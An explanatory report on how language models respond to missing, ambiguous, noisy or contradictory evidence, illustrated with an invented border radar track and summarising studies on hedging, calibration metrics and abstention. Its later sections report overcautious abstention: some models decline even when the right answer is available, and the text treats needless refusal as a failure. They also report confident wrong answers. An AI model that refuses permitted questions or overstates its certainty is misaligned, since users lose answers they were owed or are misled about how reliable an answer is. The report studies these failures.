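# How language models handle ambiguous or incomplete information, and how they misread signs of a threat

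## What an unsupported conclusion is, and the terms needed to study it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, such as a question and some documents, and writes text in reply. People use these models to summarise reports, answer questions about files and suggest what a set of observations means. Often the material they supply is missing a fact, contains a phrase with two meanings, includes a faulty sensor reading or combines reports that disagree, and the model may write a definite answer anyway. Such an answer is an unsupported conclusion, meaning a claim that goes beyond what the available evidence justifies, whether or not it later proves true. Unsupported conclusions do little harm in a trivia quiz, but they can do a great deal when the material consists of threat indicators, which are observations that someone takes as signs of hostile activity, such as a suspicious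 login or an unexplained radar track.

### Four replies to one radar track

In an invented case, a radar near a border picks up an aircraft 40 kilometres out, flying toward the border. Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio device that answers a radar's signal with an identity code, but this one sends no answer. The duty officer gives the radar log to a language model and asks what the aircraft is.

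The model could make a definite identification: "This is a military reconnaissance aircraft." It could hedge: "This is probably a military aircraft, though a civil one with a faulty transponder would look the same." It could make a clarification request, which asks for the missing information instead of guessing: "Is there a flight plan for this route, and has anyone tried the radio?" Or it could respond with abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient: "I can't tell from the log what this aircraft is."

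The definite reply is clearly unsupported. The hedged reply is better because it claims less, but "probably" still needs evidence, and nothing in the log makes a military aircraft more likely than a civil one.

Real replies mix these forms. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models treat ambiguous questions, counts refusals, answers and clarifying questions separately because a single response can contain both an answer and a question. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the lines differently. It tells an automated judge that abstention includes any reply that cannot complete a request because the question is unclear, but excludes a single answer with no disclaimer. A hedged answer does not clearly fit either description.

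These choices change results. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two people score models' replies to factual questions. The two agreed closely, but both had broken the study's rules by marking many replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers. The team had to relabel 247 replies as abstentions, a category that includes replies that only ask for clarification. It is safer to count asking and abstaining separately, because the officer can act on a question but can do little with a refusal.

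### Four defects of input

Which reply is justified depends on what is wrong with the log.

Suppose the log is accurate but nobody has attached the day's flight plans. This missing information makes the officer's question underspecified, meaning that it lacks a fact needed to settle which answer is right. If the officer can get the flight plans, the model should ask for them. If nobody can, it should abstain, or answer conditionally and state the condition. Sadi and colleagues produced questions of this kind by deleting the subject of ordinary ones, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer. Missing information is therefore a reason to hold back only when it could change the answer.

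An observer on the ground then adds a note that reads "a Falcon, heading north". This could mean the F-16 Fighting Falcon, a fighter, or the Dassault Falcon, a business jet. The note is ambiguous because both readings are valid. A justified reply sets out both or asks the observer which one was meant. Picking the fighter without mentioning the business jet is not justified, even if the fighter is the more common reading.

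How much asking is enough? OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company behind ChatGPT describes how its models should behave, offers two examples that pull in different directions. For a question about the roster of "the giants", with no context, the model should ask which team the user means or cover them all. For a question about colleges in Rochester, it should assume the city in New York and state the assumption, and here a bare question back counts as a violation. The reasoning is that a model should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question. Near a border, with an aircraft approaching, a wrong assumption costs much more than a question does. (These examples come from the version of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, the latter on false or unsupported premises, and describe the document as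 an outline of intended behaviour. It is a standard to hold models to, and no evidence of what they do.)

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that an input may permit readings that a particular model cannot reach because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model with no information about Dassault's jets, for example, cannot ask whether the input refers to one. Its reply would look reckless to the officer, but telling it to be more careful would not help much.

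Noise is a fault in the measurement that makes the available information unreliable. For example, the radar puts the aircraft's speed at 250 knots on one sweep and 600 on the next, and the signal fades in and out. A model is justified in making a rough, hedged statement or asking for a reading from another sensor, but not in stating an exact speed or making an identification that depends on one. The *Model Spec* gives an everyday example, a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. Naming the drug as ibuprofen is a violation, and so is replying "I can't answer that". The approved reply tells the user that the label is illegible and asks for the name.

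Evidence can also be contradictory. Suppose the civil aviation office reports that the track matches a scheduled cargo flight, while the observer, asked a second time, insists it is a fighter. Each report is clear on its own, but they cannot both be right. The model can describe the conflict, and it can also lean toward one report if it gives a reason, such as that the observer was looking into the sun. Abstaining on the identity is defensible as long as the reply mentions the conflict, because the officer may not have noticed it. A definite answer that silently drops one report hides the conflict, which is the most useful information in the file.

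Experiments do not always create the defect their designers intend. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 medical exam questions in two ways. In one test, they added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, but left the details unchanged. A model that ignored the warnings and answered correctly had arguably done nothing wrong, since nothing was missing. In the other test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The patient's details were again unchanged, so "none of the above" would have been a more accurate label. The tests measure how models react to a warning and to a missing option, but they do not remove clinical evidence.

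### Inventing a fact, and reading too much into a real one

Suppose the model's reply includes the sentence "The pilot ignored two radio calls," but the log records no radio calls. The model has invented a fact, which is usually called hallucination. Now suppose the reply includes the sentence "The crew has switched off the transponder to avoid detection." The signal is missing, but the model has guessed the motive, and the transponder may have broken. This is overinterpretation, which means treating a weak or ambiguous signal as stronger evidence for one explanation than it is. An officer who searches the log will discover within seconds that the radio calls were invented, but the search won't reveal that the motive is a guess, because the log confirms the missing signal.

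Existing classifications tend to blur this difference. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates text that contradicts its source from plausible text that its source does not support. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, separates text that conflicts with world knowledge from text that is unfaithful to the material in the prompt. Both distinctions are useful, but either would probably put the invented radio calls and the guessed motive in the same class.

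Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, ran into the problem when they asked three tools (ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM) about 300 documents on the American dispute over TikTok. They ran the tests in July and August 2025, and all three tools have since been updated or succeeded by newer versions. Of 40 replies, 12 contained at least one hallucination under the classification the team had borrowed, and almost every error fell into its "miscellaneous" class. A few errors were fabricated quotations, but most overstated something real. For example, the tools presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok, and described intended audiences that the documents never mentioned. One person did all the scoring, on one topic, and Hagar and colleagues treat the rates as directional. Their finding about the kind of error is more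 solid than the rates.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined models that had to back each clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation. Under a strict standard, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of claims, depending on the model. Quotations rarely contradicted the claim or had no bearing on it, so when support fell short, a real quotation usually supported part of the claim and the model had added the rest. Another language model judged the support, though the researchers checked its judgments against those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

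In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), models had to explain data from personal sensors, which is the closest material in this group to a radar track. Unsupported causes and excessive confidence made up most of the overreach. The models also read psychological states or risks to wellbeing into the data, scoring 0.167 to 0.220 for this fault when the prompt set no limits on interpretation. Scores for overreach about missing context were only 0.017 to 0.035. If this pattern holds for other sensors, a model may list what is missing from a log and still infer too much from the data that is there.

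A conclusion can also be justified and false. If the flight plan matches, the pilot answers the radio with the right call sign and a technician at the departure airport confirms a broken transponder, the officer has good reason to conclude that this is the cargo flight, even if the pilot is lying. Conversely, "military reconnaissance aircraft" is an unsupported conclusion if it is based on a silent transponder, even if it turns out to be true. Tests that only compare answers with a key don't show whether a conclusion was justified. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models correctly answered 31.8% of the questions whose subject the team had deleted. Some of those questions still held enough clues to support an answer, but on the rest, lucky guesses were counted as correct.

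### How a model produces text, and why fluency is not certainty

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In the first phase of training, developers run the model on a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

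Suppose the reply so far is "The aircraft is a". The model might give "military" a probability of 40% and "civilian" 25%, with the rest spread over other words (the figures are invented). If the software picks "military", that word becomes part of the text. Later tokens have to fit a military aircraft, so the reply may well go on to give a type and a mission. The officer sees a smooth paragraph that doesn't show the 25% probability of "civilian".

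The 40% and the 25% are probabilities of particular words, not direct measures of belief about the aircraft. "Military" and "fighter" may split the probability of much the same idea, and a word can be likely simply because people often write it in that position.

Developers then train the model further on ratings, which come from people comparing pairs of replies or from an automated judge scoring them. This training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and can decline to answer. It also affects how the assistant expresses doubt, because if raters prefer replies that sound sure, the assistant will give more of them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that common tests and automated ratings reward a fluent guess over an admission of ignorance.

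A confident sentence is therefore one that was probable in its context and of a kind that raters liked. Its tone may or may not reflect how likely it is to be true. Training can teach a model to write "I'm not sure" where it tends to be wrong, but the same process produces those words as all the others, so somebody has to check that they coincide with errors. Sadi and colleagues tested five models with publicly available weights at the end of May 2026 and found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Nobody had asked the models how sure they were, so an ordinary user would have seen the same tone.

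Verbal confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in words or as a stated percentage, as distinct from its internal probabilities. Tahermazandarani and colleagues recorded both by asking for a percentage-like score with each answer and computing the probability that the model gave to the letter of the option it chose. The second measure works for a multiple-choice exam but not for the officer's open question, which has no single letter whose probability would represent the whole answer.

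### Calibration, base rates and two kinds of mistake

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred identifications, about eighty should be right. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident. A single wrong identification can't show overconfidence, because a claim held at 80% should sometimes be wrong. A model can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If it always gives even odds on questions it gets right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated but not very helpful. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence or without any expression of doubt.

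Not every model overestimates its chance of being correct, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as doing so systematically. In the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 (August 2025) answered 82% to 84% of the questions correctly in the versions with added warnings, and its stated confidence was slightly too low. It was the only one of the five models that was comparatively well calibrated.

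The base rate is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. For the officer, it is the share of silent aircraft near this border that turn out to be hostile. If hardly any are hostile, even a suspicious-looking track is more likely to have an innocent explanation than its appearance suggests. A model that ignores the base rate will overestimate the threat from such tracks.

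Base rates can also be misused as a substitute for evidence about the individual case. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a person and looked at what the models added. Even GPT-4o mini, the tersest model in the study, had an over-inference rate of 45.1%. Some of the additions came from group statistics, such as the assumption that a software engineer probably has a minimalist flat. If most silent aircraft on this route belonged to smugglers, the officer could fairly write "smugglers are the most likely explanation", but would need evidence about this particular aircraft to write "this is a smuggler's aircraft".

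The officer can make two kinds of mistake when deciding: a false alarm, which reports a threat that does not exist, and a miss, which fails to report a real one. With the same evidence, reducing one tends to increase the other. An officer who raises the alarm for every silent transponder will miss few attackers but will scramble fighters for many broken radios. The word "cautious" is ambiguous here. A cautious analyst withholds a judgement that the evidence does not support, while a cautious air-defence commander may want every doubtful track treated as hostile. An instruction to "be cautious" could therefore make a model either more or less likely to report a threat.

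Excessive caution is also a failure, and some ways of scoring conceal it. Sadi and colleagues therefore report both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers. A model that abstains on every difficult question can have a very low selective risk but be of little use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also treats answering a hard mathematics problem with "This question is too hard for me" as a violation.

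A model that answered "insufficient information" for every radar track would never raise a false alarm. But it would also give the officer no more information than the log did, even when the aircraft was hostile and the flight plans, the radio and the observer's note together were enough to show it.

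## How confidence and error are measured

To catch a model that abstains on everything or guesses at everything, an evaluator needs to know whether each answer was right and how sure the model was. Evaluators can usually check whether an answer was right against an answer key. Confidence is harder to measure because they can't observe it directly. Researchers estimate it from what the model states, the probabilities of its tokens, or how far its repeated answers agree. These methods require different kinds of access to the model, and their results often conflict.

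### What the model states

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to read it from the model's reply. An evaluator can add "give your confidence as a percentage" to the prompt or look for hedges in an ordinary reply. This works with any model that returns text, including commercial models whose inner workings aren't public. But the percentage is itself generated text, and sometimes the model doesn't produce a usable one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, got a readable percentage from GPT-4.1 mini on only 39 of 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

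When a model hedges without being asked to, its answer is more likely to be wrong, but unhedged answers are often wrong too. In the factual test by Sadi and colleagues, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

Stated percentages also tend to stay high when questions get harder. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o (all versions from the first half of 2024) physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. They compared the results with a 2008 finding by the psychologists Moore and Healy that people underestimate their scores on easy tests and overestimate them on hard ones. The models erred in the same directions, but their confidence followed difficulty less closely than people's did. Between high-school biology and expert chemistry, Llama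 3's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 30.6%, while the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 2.1 to 50.7 percentage points. On 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA set, GPT-4o stated 87% confidence on average and got 31% right.

Part of the problem seems to be asking for the answer and the confidence together. Xu and colleagues also showed the models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer, without requesting any answers. GPT-4o's estimates then followed difficulty much better. It estimated 75% on an easier set, where it scored 74%, and 25% on SimpleQA, where it scored 36%. Llama 3's calibration improved on hard questions but got worse on easy ones, and in college biology the gap rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. The method also gives only one number for ten questions, so the duty officer can't use it to decide which of ten identifications to doubt.

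In the same study, Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Accuracy stayed about the same, but stated confidence went up for the expert and down for the layman. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave lower confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same for both. The researchers contradict themselves on race, describing the Asian persona as more confident in one place and less confident in another. People often open a prompt with a line like "You are an experienced intelligence analyst". If current models behave like these older ones, that line could raise stated confidence without improving the analysis.

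### The probabilities of its tokens

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can use them directly to measure confidence, but access is not always possible. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5, and the cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call.

For a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence can be calculated by scaling the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they add up to one, then taking the probability of the chosen letter. This figure can be far from the model's stated confidence. On the version of the medical test with the correct options removed, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97.0%, but the letter it chose had an average probability of 28.0%. Four equally likely letters would have 25% each, so the model was close to picking at random. GPT-4o's two figures, 86.3% and 88.3%, were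 close together, but both were much too high for a test it mostly failed.

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long sentences score lower than short ones simply because they are long. Evaluators often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe this correction as having little theoretical justification in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Averaging also doesn't account for different wordings of the same meaning, such as "warplane" and "military jet". The probability is still split between them, so a model that is sure of the meaning looks uncertain.

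One workaround, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token for "true". This reduces an open question to a choice between two tokens, but it relies on the model to judge its own answer.

Turning on a model's reasoning can reverse the relationship between token probability and accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer at once or write out a chain of reasoning first. With reasoning off, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were more likely to be right when their token probability was high, but with reasoning on, they were less likely to be right. A probability cut-off tuned in one mode could therefore let through the worse answers in the other.

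### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model can pick tokens at random, so the same question can produce different replies. An evaluator can ask the question ten or fifty times and count how many replies agree. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed, and it assumes that a model that is guessing will guess differently each time.

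With four options, counting is trivial. With open answers, somebody has to decide which replies mean the same thing, and Farquhar and colleagues built a method for this called semantic entropy. They drew ten answers to each question and had another language model judge whether each answer implied the other. Answers that implied each other went into one group. They then computed the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, over the groups instead of over the wordings:

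SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version calculates p(c) by adding up the token probabilities of the answers in each group, while a simpler one uses the share of answers in the group. Suppose the officer's model gives ten answers in ten different wordings, seven meaning "military" and three meaning "civil". Semantic entropy is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten meant "military", it would be zero. Entropy computed over the wordings would be about 2.30 in both cases, because all ten wordings differ.

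To compare methods, Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, P(True) 0.70 and entropy over wordings 0.69. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When asked for the launch date of a British broadcaster's digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

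Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned something false can repeat it every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors for which fifteen further samples all matched the original answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they didn't. This drop is largely due to how the errors were selected, since semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers and these answers all agreed. It is more worrying that the AUROC of other measures also fell, from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probability and from 0.76 to 0.63 for P(True). Larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more.

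In Ding's study, 53 people in a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options, since a model that favours a position will choose it every time. The participants had not recorded which versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison in May 2026 on 48 questions, with versions dated April 2025. Both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent.

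Reasoning seems to make a model's remaining errors harder to find by asking the same question again. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched, at two model sizes and on five sets of questions, and the rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, so this result is not an argument against using it.

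A different model may catch errors that one model makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error throughout, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error in only 9.6% of cases. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even among the 5% of answers with the least uncertainty, as measured by the model's own consistency, disagreement between models was higher when the answer was wrong. However, Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but its agreement is not independent evidence that an answer is right.

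Disagreement between replies can also have more than one cause. If the replies about the observer's "Falcon" split between a fighter and a business jet, the note may have two readings, or the model may not know the answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that common uncertainty scores, even in combination, do not distinguish an ambiguous question from a lack of knowledge, and that adding a prediction of whether the question was ambiguous made errors easier to predict. The officer would want to know which it is, because an ambiguous note can be clarified by asking the observer, while a gap in the model's knowledge requires another source.

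### One hundred identifications

Suppose a model identifies 100 radar tracks. It gives 60 of its answers at 95% confidence, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at 65% confidence, and 24 are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and weights the gap by the bin's share of the answers:

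ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Accuracy in the upper bin is 42/60, or 70%, so the gap is 0.25. Accuracy in the lower bin is 24/40, or 60%, so the gap is 0.05. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.119 and Mistral-7B had one of 0.489 on the unaltered medical questions of Tahermazandarani and colleagues.

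ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If 36 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, with an ECE of 0.25. If all 100 answers were then put in a single bin, the two errors would largely cancel. Average confidence would be 83% and accuracy 78%, so the ECE would be only 0.05.

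An officer may care less about the average gap than about errors that arrive with great confidence. The unsafe confident error rate, or UCER, counts these as a share of all answers, given a confidence threshold t:

UCER = (wrong answers with confidence of at least t) / N

With a threshold of 90%, the original example has 18 such errors, so the UCER is 18%.

Now suppose the officer sees only the answers above that threshold and the system withholds the rest. Two numbers describe the bargain:

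Coverage = (answers with confidence of at least t) / N

Selective risk = (wrong answers with confidence of at least t) / (answers with confidence of at least t)

Coverage is 60/100, or 60%, and selective risk is 18/60, or 30%. Their product is the UCER. With no threshold, the error rate would have been 34%, so the officer has given up 40 identifications to lower it by four points.

This model's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer has higher confidence in 30% of pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 19%, and the rest are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.55. The hedges in the study by Sadi and colleagues had a similar AUROC of 0.56.

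Calibration and separation are different properties, and it is easy to fix one without changing the other. Relabeling every 95% as 70% and every 65% as 60% reduces the ECE to zero. The UCER also drops to zero, because no answer reaches the 90% threshold any more. But the AUROC is still 0.55, and the identifications are the same as before. Conversely, a model that put 99% on every right answer and 97% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its percentages would badly mislead anyone who took them literally.

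A confidence signal with a respectable AUROC may not improve decisions. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting repeated answers by confidence, on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the plain one. Althoubi recommends judging a confidence signal by the decisions it changes.

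These formulas also don't distinguish false alarms from misses, which is a problem for threat assessment. The ECE, the UCER and the selective risk would be the same whether the 18 confident errors were airliners that the model called hostile or attackers that it called civil. An evaluator has to count false alarms and misses separately, then choose a threshold based on how much harm each does.

### Why a test needs incomplete questions

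A model can score well on every one of these measures without detecting that evidence is missing. For example, a model that gets 80% of exam questions right and states 80% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. It can achieve this without checking whether a question contains the necessary facts, because on this exam the questions always do. If someone removed the decisive symptom from each question, the model's accuracy might fall to 50% while its stated confidence stayed at 80%.

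GPT-5's results in the medical test show that good calibration does not ensure that a model will abstain when it should. Its ECE on unaltered questions was only 0.040, but when the correct option was removed, it chose "insufficient information" 19.2% of the time. GPT-4o was worse calibrated on the unaltered questions but chose that option twice as often.

A test of how models handle missing information should use each item twice, once with the decisive fact and once without it, as Sadi and colleagues did. If the incomplete questions come from somewhere else, they may be harder or more obscure than the complete ones, and it will be unclear whether the missing fact or the harder subject caused the errors. For the officer's model, the test would pair a radar log that has the day's flight plans attached with the same log without them. A model can't pass on both versions by always answering or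 always abstaining. If it is equally confident on both, its confidence doesn't reflect the missing flight plans.

The deletion has to matter, of course: a model that answers alike with and without the radar operator's name is right to do so.

### Faulty keys, labels and questions

All of these numbers depend on the answer key being correct. Suppose that six of the 18 confident errors in the worked example were right answers that the key had wrong. Correcting the key would lower the UCER from 18% to 12%, selective risk from 30% to 20%, and the ECE from 0.17 to 0.11. Mistakes in the key matter more as models improve. GPT-5 made only 17 high-confidence errors on the 500 unaltered medical questions, so even a few wrong entries in the key would noticeably change its rate of such errors.

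Some questions are faulty even though their answer key is correct. Of the 142 questions that Sadi and colleagues used, 14 referred to answer options that the prompt didn't show ("Which of the following..."). The supposedly complete versions of these questions were therefore also incomplete, and 91.8% of the models' answers to them were wrong. Excluding these 14 questions lowers the error rate on complete questions from 39.1% to 34.1%.

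The clarification requests that the two raters in that study had marked as errors would have distorted the results more. The team relabelled 247 replies, 238 of which were responses to shortened questions. With the corrected labels, 34.5% of the responses to those questions were wrong answers. If all 238 had counted as errors, the figure would have been about 68%, because sensible requests for clarification would have been counted together with made-up answers.

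Some automated graders are influenced by the length of an answer, according to work by Santilli and colleagues (2025) that Althoubi cites. If a confidence score also varies with length, it will appear to predict whether the answer is correct when it is partly predicting the grader's mistakes. Althoubi avoided this problem by accepting only exact matches, which is possible for numbers and option letters but would not work for a paragraph about a radar track.

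Benchmark questions can also be underspecified unintentionally. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), as cited by Sadi and colleagues, estimate that a large share are, and report that rewriting such questions raises accuracy. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper includes the example "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The question leaves out the country, the sport and the year, yet a typical answer key lists one club. A model therefore gets the point for correctly guessing the intended league, but not for asking which championship the user means.

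## What models do when information is missing or a question is ambiguous

Most models answer an incomplete question as if it were complete. They usually don't ask for the missing fact, and they seldom mention that they have filled it in themselves. Some models released in 2026 hold back from answering much more often than others, but they sometimes do so when nothing is missing.

### Questions without their subject

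The paired test by Sadi and colleagues gives the clearest figures because it compares each question with a shortened version of itself. The team took 142 questions from public test sets and classed 78 as general (trivia and school geography) and 64 as specialist (mostly clinical questions and questions written to cause mistakes). The team gave both versions to five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B.

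When the question was complete, the models answered 98.3% of the time. When its subject was missing, they asked for it or declined on 33.7% of prompts, with little variation across the five models (31.7% to 35.9%). They answered the rest, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Those two error rates cover somewhat different questions, since the models left a third of the incomplete ones unanswered. A stricter comparison uses only the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. In 97 of them, the model was right on the complete version and wrong on the incomplete one, while the reverse happened in only 20. The missing subject therefore caused errors, but the number varied by model. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, and Nemotron's from 40.7% to 43.5%.

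Right answers fell from 59.9% of replies to complete questions to 31.8% of replies to incomplete ones, while wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. A user who only counted mistakes would not have noticed that the answers they did receive were less likely to be right.

About three quarters of all wrong answers carried no hedge, so their wording gave little warning that they were wrong. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The model stated which subject it had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%). The Rochester example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for such a statement. The team found the 27 by searching for particular wordings, so it may have missed a few.

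The 52.0% error rate measures how often the models failed to guess what the questioner had in mind, not how often they made false statements. Sadi and colleagues scored the shortened questions against the original answer key. If a model answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" with "Sioux", its answer is true of Sitting Bull, but it is marked wrong because the original question was about Geronimo and the key lists Apache. This is still a failure for someone relying on the answer, but a different one from not knowing Geronimo's tribe.

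The 33.7% figure has its own weakness, because all but one of the 239 replies behind it come from the team's later, AI-assisted relabelling. The team published every altered label so that others can check it, but the figure does not come from two raters working independently.

The settings also favoured quick answers. The team switched reasoning off for the two Gemma models and set it to the lowest level for the other three. They also asked for accurate and concise answers in the system prompt, which may have discouraged the models from asking questions. The results cover open models answering quickly, so they don't show what a model would do after thinking at length.

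### Warnings and missing options

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave models 500 medical questions, each in four versions, one plain and three with increasingly strong warnings that information might be missing. In the mildest warning, the researchers noted that some clinical details might be incomplete. In the strongest, they wrote that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty and asked the model to answer cautiously if unsure. The last two columns of the table come from their separate test, in which "insufficient information" replaced the correct option. All figures are percentages, and a wrong answer counts as confident if the model stated a confidence above 80%.

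| Model | Accuracy: plain / strongest warning | Stated confidence: plain / strongest warning | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Confident wrong answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 / 83.6 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 / 80.4 | 90.9 / 89.5 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 / 68.2 | 90.1 / 86.0 | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0 / 75.0 | 90.8 / 89.5 | 15.6 | 82.8 |
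| Mistral-7B | 49.8 / 49.6 | 98.7 / 97.1 | 23.8 | 76.0 |

Accuracy barely changed as uncertainty increased, and GPT-4o's rose slightly, although the paper's abstract says accuracy degraded. Four of the five models were overconfident with or without a warning, while GPT-5 was slightly underconfident throughout. The strongest warning reduced GPT-4o mini's confident errors from 24.8% of all answers to 16.2%.

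The Llama-3 figures for the second test contain a mistake. The researchers report that the model chose "insufficient information" on 15.6% of questions and a wrong option on 79.8%, which leaves 4.6% unexplained. They also report confident wrong answers on 82.8% of questions, which is higher than the 79.8% reported for all wrong answers. The other four rows are consistent.

Clinical evidence doesn't become insufficient when a test removes the right option. Given a textbook case of appendicitis and a list without appendicitis, a good doctor would say that the list is wrong. A model that picks the nearest remaining diagnosis draws an unsupported conclusion, but "insufficient information" is also a false answer, even though the test scores it as correct. GPT-5's low rate of choosing that answer could come from recklessness or from taking its wording literally. The missing option did affect GPT-5,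 because its average stated confidence dropped from 80.9% to 69.1%, by far the largest fall among the five models.

There was also no control version that offered "insufficient information" alongside the right answer, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's 38.2% was a response to the missing option or a habit.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) fixed both problems in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They tested eight models from 2026, all at high reasoning effort, on 194 questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had four substantive options plus "I abstain from answering", which is not a false statement no matter what the evidence shows. One version of each question included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Each model answered each version three times. The last column below is approximate, calculated from the published rates.

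| Model | Abstained, right option present (%) | Abstained, right option removed (%) | Right when it answered, right option present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |
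| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 52 |

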